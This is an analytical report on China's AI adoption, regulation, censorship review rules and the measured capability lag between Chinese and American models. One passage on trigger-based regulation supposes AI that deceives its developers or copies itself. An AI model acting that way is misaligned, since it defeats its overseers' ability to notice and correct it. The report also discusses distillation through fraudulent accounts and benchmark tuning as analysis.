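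Rising output per worker can help distinguish real use from box-ticking, and Arcesati considers it more telling than a count of robots. The International Labour Organization reported in September that some Chinese manufacturers had become 20 to 30% more efficient after adopting AI, but "some" could mean only a handful. The Qingdao factory says it saves over 3 million yuan a year. If each member of the 80-person team that prepared its data cost 100,000 yuan, the factory would need nearly three years to recover the 8 million yuan. A firm that only wanted to please an inspector would be unlikely to spend that much, but many small firms couldn't afford to.

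### Is China bad at spreading technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued for years that foreigners overrate Chinese technology because they look at what China invents instead of how widely it uses inventions. He distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce something new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread it through the economy. In his view, diffusion matters most for a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses in many industries and needs further inventions to yield its benefits. Electricity is the standard example. In a South China Morning Post interview, which the blog post *China vs. USA* (2026) partly reprints, Ding says that electricity did not boost American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

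His main measurement comes from *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a congressional commission. He took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and sorted some of the indicators into his two categories. Innovation included research spending by a country's top three companies, and diffusion included links between businesses and universities. He averaged each country's ranks in each category. China came close to the United States on innovation but was about 20 places behind on diffusion, a shortfall he calls a "diffusion deficit".

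In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applies the idea to AI. He cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. He adds that China lacked skilled AI practitioners and that its firms were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software and industrial robots.

The table sets his measures beside newer ones.

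| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Universities with at least one author at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,000 |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 166 | 307 |
| Use of generative AI, 2025 | 42.8% | 54.6% |
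| Use of cloud computing | about 28% | about 60% |

Ding's averages are crude. He chose the indicators himself, and several of them measure conditions that help technology spread rather than the spread itself. Middle-income countries also tend to rank low on any indicator that depends on what ordinary firms can afford.

His argument about robots looks dated. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese makers supplied 55% of them, though foreign makers' sales in China grew faster that year. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the data, credits a national strategy that Beijing launched ten years ago.

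By the federation's new figure, China still has far fewer robots per worker than the United States. In late 2024 the federation had put China well ahead, at 470 per 10,000 workers. China has about 2 million robots, so the new figure implies some 120 million manufacturing workers, while the old one implied fewer than 40 million. The federation seems to have started counting people in small workshops. Both figures can be informative, because large Chinese factories may be highly automated while the small ones Ding worries about are not. Neither measures the spread of AI, because most industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement.

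The gap between the Chinese and American rates of generative AI use is smaller than it looks. China's 602 million users are 42.8% of its whole population, including infants and the very old, while the American figure appears to come from a survey of people aged 18 to 64. China has roughly 900 million people in that age range. If a fifth of its users were younger or older, the Chinese rate for that range would be about 54%, practically the same as the American one.

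Ding's argument holds up better for business software. Chinese firms are still far behind in cloud computing, and few manufacturers use large models. Ben Murphy of CSET also points out in the DigiChina forum that Chinese discoveries tend to happen in state universities and institutes, whose researchers have little contact with the companies that could turn those discoveries into products. The 2021 Five-Year Plan called for giving companies a bigger role in innovation. The new one devotes a chapter to it, which Murphy reads as an admission that the problem is getting worse.

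How much this matters for AGI depends on how AGI arrives. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), also by Ding, describes AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint that one country wins by introducing AGI first. If he is right, the use of AI by small firms in Qinghai matters more than a few months' lead at DeepSeek or OpenAI. But if the first country to build AGI could use it to speed up its research and stay ahead, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would matter much less. Historical cases such as electricity can't settle this, since no earlier technology could do research.

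### Waiting for trouble and opening test zones

The law professor Angela Zhang argues in the DigiChina forum that law is part of how China gets new technology into use, though foreign observers often treat it as irrelevant to technology or a drag on it. She describes two methods, both named in the new Five-Year Plan.

Under "trigger-based regulation", officials let companies go ahead without detailed rules and step in quickly once a problem becomes visible, widespread and politically awkward. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes much the same pattern in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), with regulators issuing narrow rules in response to particular problems instead of one general AI law. They issued such rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for deepfakes in 2023. But Singer and Sheehan judge that many of the provisions on algorithms, such as a duty to "actively transmit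 positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

This method suits harms that people notice early and can undo. It is much riskier for AI that might deceive its developers or copy itself, because by the time anyone notices a problem, even a quick response could be too late.

Chinese officials use "sandbox regulation" for technologies that existing law would block. They set aside zones where companies can operate under temporary rules, and gradually use the results to write permanent ones. Traffic law, for example, assumes a human driver, so a driverless taxi can't operate legally until someone decides who is liable for a crash, how insurance works and what tests the car must pass. Angela Zhang credits this approach with the spread of robotaxis to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, compared with six in the United States. *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (潮涌AI, 2026) reports that Baidu's service,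 Apollo Go, was in 30 cities by October, though that total may include cities abroad.

Counting cities exaggerates China's lead in driverless cars. In late 2025 the American company Waymo had about 2,500 cars, more than twice as many as Pony.ai, one of Baidu's main Chinese rivals. The list of American cities is short partly because of American law, but also because companies chose to expand slowly, even in Arizona and Texas, which had allowed driverless cars for years.

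Chinese fleets have grown quickly since then. 刘 (2026) reports in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis worldwide at the end of September 2026, and its competitor WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later. Pony.ai says its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run, counting depreciation, charging, remote assistance, cleaning, insurance, parking and data. WeRide's cars in China average 21 trips a day, so these services are clearly more than demonstrations.

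The companies as a whole still lose money. In the third quarter, each spent more on research than it earned in revenue. WeRide's robotaxi revenue just passed 100 million yuan for the quarter, but more than 90% of it came from abroad, so its robotaxis in China brought in only about 10 million yuan. The test zones have given Chinese companies experience and a product they can export, but not yet a home market that could pay for their research.

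### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Angela Zhang concedes that sharp swings in regulation can frighten investors and founders, as they did from late 2020. That November, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares, days before what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power and opened a security investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York. They also wiped out most of the private tutoring industry.

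The timing fits the cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe, in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong. The economy had recovered from the first lockdowns, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the economy was weak again, and the government changed course.

The crackdown's effect on AI research is harder to establish than its effect on investment. The timing suggests that it slowed research. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, five months before officials stopped Ant's listing, and China's largest technology companies spent the next two years worrying about regulators when they might have been scaling up language models. But ChatGPT also surprised Google, which was under no such pressure. Some important Chinese work also continued. BAAI released Wudao 2.0 in June 2021, and that year the hedge fund behind DeepSeek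 was buying about 10,000 Nvidia chips. The most likely harm is that some companies were never founded because investors had left, and there is no way to count them.

### Political rules for data and answers

In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. No company that trains on billions of web pages could do that. Ding called the proposal a serious obstacle to releasing models to the public. Chinese scholars criticised it openly, and Baidu lobbied against it in private. In the much softer final rules of July 2023, regulators asked developers to take effective measures to improve the data.

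A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security review. A national standards committee set out the tests in February 2024. The developer must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes attacks on the socialist system. Staff must check at least 4,000 random items from the training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. The developer also needs a list of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. A separate list of at least 500 questions covers subjects the model should be willing to discuss, such as Chinese politics, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that won't talk about China at all.

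The review delayed some products. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the rules had taken effect. Approvals later became routine. Singer and Sheehan count 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but the rules were in force for only the last four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to 20. Regulators may also have become less worried about chatbots, because an unacceptable answer about Taiwan reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

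The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model, test it and use it internally without a review, so the rules slow sales more than research. They could still make a model worse if removing political material from its training data damaged its general abilities, or if training it to avoid some subjects made it evasive about others.

One piece of evidence suggests that censorship does little damage to a model's abilities. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese version avoided, and reported that the new model did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. If censorship had been holding R1 back, the retraining might have improved its results, though a short retraining could not restore knowledge that the original training data lacked.

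The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and found serious security flaws in 19% of them. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%, although the location makes no difference to the code. CrowdStrike suspected that political training had taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, which then affected its other work. It did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose. The experiment covered one model from early 2025, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws. Still, the result shows how political training might reduce a model's quality in ways that ordinary tests would miss.

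Neither result gives much reason to think that content rules will keep China from building more general AI. Developers are now mostly trying to improve models' abilities in mathematics, programming and science, where very little is politically sensitive. The rules are more likely to harm performance in history, law and social science, since a model that has learned to avoid certain facts about the Party will be a poor research assistant on modern China.

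Official attention can also be a burden. DeepSeek's success led authorities in its home province to screen investors before they met the company's leaders and to tell headhunters not to approach its staff, according to press reports that Singer and Sheehan cite. The instruction to headhunters helps DeepSeek keep its researchers, but it also stops them from taking what they know to other Chinese companies, which is one of the main ways research methods spread.

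### What police data did for facial recognition

The best evidence that the state can improve AI by using it comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese firms that sold the technology to local police. A firm that wins such a contract can train its software on police video, which no private company could collect on the same scale. It can then use what it learns in products for shops, banks and offices.

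The economists compared police contracts with one another, because better firms probably win more contracts and comparing winners with losers would be misleading. They used procurement records to estimate how much surveillance video each police agency could collect, then separated contracts that came with a lot of data from those that came with little. They also counted the software products each firm registered with the government before and after its contract, separating those made for the state from those made for commercial customers. Both kinds of contract gave a firm a police customer and its money, so a difference in later commercial products should come mainly from the data.

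Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They also produced more software for storing and processing data, which is consistent with their having received much more of it. But the study counted products, so it doesn't show that the software recognised faces more accurately. Cities with many cameras may also differ from other cities in ways that help local firms, and the economists' additional comparisons can reduce this problem but not remove it.

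The result may not apply to general-purpose models. Face recognition is the same task for the police and a bank, so data from one directly helps the other. Police records would do little to help a language model write code or prove a theorem. The police also had video that nobody else could get, while any developer can collect the public web pages that make up much of a language model's training data. A lack of chips now holds back the largest Chinese developers more than a lack of text does.

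The new Five-Year Plan calls for national collections of training data and high-quality datasets for particular industries. Hospital scans might improve medical AI much as police video improved facial recognition, and access to city streets already gives robotaxi companies data they couldn't collect elsewhere. Embodied AI would probably gain the most, because developers can't download records of robots handling objects such as headlights.

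## How close Chinese models are to American ones

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, according to most of the careful estimates from 2026, and the lag may have grown since October. In early October, Bloomberg and several Chinese outlets reported that the gap had shrunk to 3%, but on 8 December no Chinese model made the top ten of a well-known ranking. These two results come from different tests, and the choice of test can change the measured gap more than a new model does.

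### The leading models

Artificial Analysis (2026), an American testing company, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that runs from 0 to 100. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on 8 December, and that a model needed 51 points to make the top ten.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
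| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol (one of its cheaper models) | 57 |
| MiniMax, Shanghai | MiniMax-M4 | 47 |
| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (October) |
| Z.ai, Beijing (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-5.4 | 42 |

DeepSeek released its newest model, V4.1 Flash 1017, in October. Artificial Analysis ranked it and Z.ai's older GLM-5.3 highest among models whose weights anyone could already download. The DeepSeek model also came second worldwide on Artificial Analysis's separate cybersecurity index, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Alibaba previewed its most powerful model, Qwen3.8-Max, in July.

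Rankings change quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking based on users' votes. Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Intelligence Index that month. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

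Chinese models are usually cheap, but some have lost that advantage. GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the index, five times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost less in October, at $2.11 per task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much per task as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 송 (2026), *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap, because some models use more tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens during testing, compared with 87 million for the median model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

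### Where the 3% figure comes from

The 3% figure comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. He compared the best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench, a public leaderboard that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming and language. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the American score.

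ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to earlier Bloomberg Intelligence figures, the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

The 3% figure compares one model from each country on one leaderboard, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. If the scores are roughly percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's, which sounds much worse than a 3% gap. Lea himself warned that such rankings change. Some coverage left out these details, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the figure without naming the test.

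Stanford's 2026 AI Index has a similar number from a different kind of test. It found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% as of March, according to Caixin Global (2026). The comparison comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Many questions on Arena are also fairly easy, so the votes are a poor guide to which model is better at hard research problems.

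### How a small gap can hide a long lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a model from educational testing to compare AI systems. It treats them as students and the tasks as exam questions. On the scale CAISI uses, the formula is

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

An extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. The odds are the share of tasks it solves divided by the share it fails, so raising them from 1 to 10 means solving about 91% of tasks instead of 50%.

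In spring 2026, CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With a 460-point difference, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of school mathematics problems and 44% on a private programming test, so the rating formula predicts 99.8% and 92% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 actually scored 100% and 78%. The programming prediction was too high, but the gap between the models was still much larger in programming (34 percentage points) than in mathematics (3 points).

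The same arithmetic can make a steady lag look like rapid catching up. Suppose a follower stays exactly eight months behind, and the leader's odds on one fixed test grow tenfold every eight months, starting from 50% in month 0.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 24% | 52 | 8 months |
| 8 | 91% | 50% | 41 | 8 months |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 21 | 8 months |
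| 16 | 99% | 91% | 8 | 8 months |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97% | 3 | 8 months |

At month 20 the follower is as far behind as ever, even though its scores have almost caught up. A harder test would show a large gap again.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figures fell similarly, but saturation probably explains only part of the fall. LiveBench's top scores are in the low 80s, so models still have room to improve. On the curve in this example, scores of 81.1 and 83.4 would be only about two and a half weeks apart. The rest of the difference between LiveBench and CAISI probably comes from which skills they test and how well developers have prepared for them.

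### Estimates of the lag in months

The most common way to measure the lag is to find how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for a race, but estimating it requires a forecast. All the estimates in the table are backward-looking.

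| Chinese models | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight models, mostly Chinese | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | US government tests | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | US government tests | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
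| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests in roughly the way CAISI does. It accounts for how hard each test is, so it gives more information about strong models than a simple average does. Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American.

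The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, about five months after OpenAI released o3, which had a slightly higher score. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Qwen3-Max by the end of December, so the lag had grown to eight months. The lag grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese release, then drops suddenly, and headlines tend to appear just after the drop.

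China seems to be fewer months behind the US in 2026, though the gap in ability has barely changed. At the end of 2025, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by 8 points, or four months. That implies the frontier was advancing by about 24 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the period since September 2024. The comparison is rough because open-weight models are not all Chinese, but it fits the pattern of both sides speeding up.

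Kimi K3.1 Pro also caught up quickly on one measure but remained far behind on another. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took 93 days to match an American model on Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which tracks ability over time. It still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index.

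CAISI's estimates are fairly trustworthy, though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls and may welcome evidence that China is behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with their developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, it also used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5 to 10%. But it switched off some safety filters on the American models, which the public can't do, so part of the American lead is unavailable to ordinary users.

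In July, experts were still arguing about whether American models led Chinese ones by months or weeks. Some had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* But by November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in its headline of a lag of up to nine months.

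### Public tests and private ones

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test without improving the model generally. They may train on similar problems, choose settings that suit the test, or accidentally include the answers in the training data. They also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or agents, and none covered work on long texts. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

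CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two software tests that are useful to compare. In the public one, models fix real faults in well-known programs. In the other, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, they rewrite a program in a different programming language.

| Model | Public software test | Private software test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
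| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 scores about the same on the public and private tests, but both Chinese models score at least 30 points lower on the private one. This suggests that their developers tuned them to public tests. However, Opus 4.8 also drops by 26 points, so either Anthropic does some tuning too or the private test requires skills that the public one doesn't measure. The Chinese models may just be worse at this kind of long task, and their developers may have done nothing unusual to prepare for the public test.

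When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index on 27 October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of the American GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind, although neither model had changed. Kimi scored 55 and Astra 53 on the old version, compared with 46 and 57 on the new one. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. The company also removed three tests and added harder ones in programming and scientific research, so the results can't show how much of the 13-point swing came from secrecy and how much from difficulty. scaling01 had already objected in July that the company sets the index's weights by hand, and said the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

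Chinese models can do well on private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a fully private test of office work, in which models read thousands of files and produce spreadsheets and presentations. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. If these ratings work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's only about 54% of the time. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. K3 also did far worse than the leading American models on cyber tasks when British and American government testers assessed it in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

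### American models that the public can't use

Comparisons of public models leave out models that companies are still testing. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and a small group of partners got it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. An American lead could therefore exist for three and a half months before it appeared in rankings of public models. Anthropic may have changed the model after February, so the delay could be shorter.

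Chinese companies also test models before they release them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to China's lag, not the full three and a half months. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America might add about a month.

scaling01 argued in July that K3 had caught up only with the previous American generation, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back larger models. Events in the autumn support this. In the weeks after 27 October the best American score on the new index rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

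Outsiders may also learn less about Chinese models in the future. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, so the rule may change little at first, but officials could tighten it later.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

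The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) calls the accusations groundless, and adds that Chinese models now face stricter American scrutiny and might be banned. American companies distill Chinese models too. Nvidia has trained some of its Nemotron models on DeepSeek's outputs, though DeepSeek allows this.

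Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation has helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek V3's main training data. Distilled text on that scale can't have supplied much of a model's general knowledge. It could matter far more in the last stages of training, which use much less data to teach a model to reason and use tools.

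scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. Between August and October 2025, Chinese developers began to improve faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this. So could intensive training on the skills the index measured, or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead. scaling01 concludes only that distillation explains some part of the progress.

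Uneven results are another possible sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker in cybersecurity. American models refuse many requests in that field, so competitors have less to copy. Moonshot may also have had little commercial reason to work on cybersecurity.

Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking, because a developer needs a stronger model to copy. American companies can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. If China's lag kept growing after these measures, that would be some evidence that copying had been important, but the chip shortage could also explain the growth.

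### Will a Chinese model take the lead?

State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* considers a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. Chinese models have already led some narrower rankings. GLM-5.2 took first place in a ranking of programming agents in June, and K3 led one for web page design in July. No Chinese model has led the Intelligence Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the prediction has not yet come true if it refers to general ability.

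Extending past trends gives conflicting forecasts of whether China will overtake the United States. In July scaling01 fitted curves to both countries' scores on the Intelligence Index and projected that China would take the lead in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. The same method showed no overtaking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. The best Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. An 18-point deficit in December makes it look very unlikely that Moonshot will pass Anthropic in February.

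Chinese AI leaders disagree as well. Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since fallen to two or three months. He did not say China would overtake the United States. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, said in the same article that China still had to catch up in chips and basic AI design, and needed more breakthroughs of its own.

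At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Tang said at the same conference that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was more optimistic. People who run these companies have reasons to sound confident to investors, so their doubts are probably more informative than their optimism.

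The best argument for China may be its number of competitors. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. At different times in 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax each had the best Chinese model on at least one major measure. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of finding the next important method, there would be a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, but the Chinese companies' chances are correlated because they are all short of chips and read the same papers. Many may also run out of money. Lea thinks the Chinese industry might not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete in the home market.

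### Could AI-assisted research widen the lag?

According to 虎嗅网, one reason the gap has widened is AI's growing role in American research. It reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, AI agents now do the equivalent of 5.7 days of work per researcher each working day, up from half a day. If better models speed up development of the next ones, the country with the best models should pull further ahead.

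How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how quickly the follower gets similar AI tools. Suppose both countries' models improve by one unit a month and China's are six months behind. If AI assistance then doubles the American rate while the Chinese rate stays the same, after a year the gap will have tripled from 6 units to 18, and the lag will have grown from six months to nine.

If the pace of Chinese progress also doubles after six months, because Chinese models have reached the level at which American ones became useful for research, the lag is back to six months at the end of the year. But the gap is then 12 units, twice what it was at the start. A constant lag could therefore become more dangerous for the follower, since each month of lag would represent more progress.

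Chinese developers may not get the full benefit of agents even when their models are good enough, because agents need chips to run. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. But Chinese researchers can use any open-weight model. They also benefit from published methods, whether a person or an AI discovered them, though American companies could reduce that benefit by publishing less.

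The December ranking is too recent to show that AI-assisted research has widened the lag. A single American release can widen the gap by several points in a month, and a strong Chinese release could narrow it again. Still, it is a bad sign for China that MiniMax-M4 and GLM-5.4, both new, didn't reach the top ten. If Chinese models take longer than three to six months to match Fable 5.2 on private tests, the case that American companies are pulling away will be much stronger.
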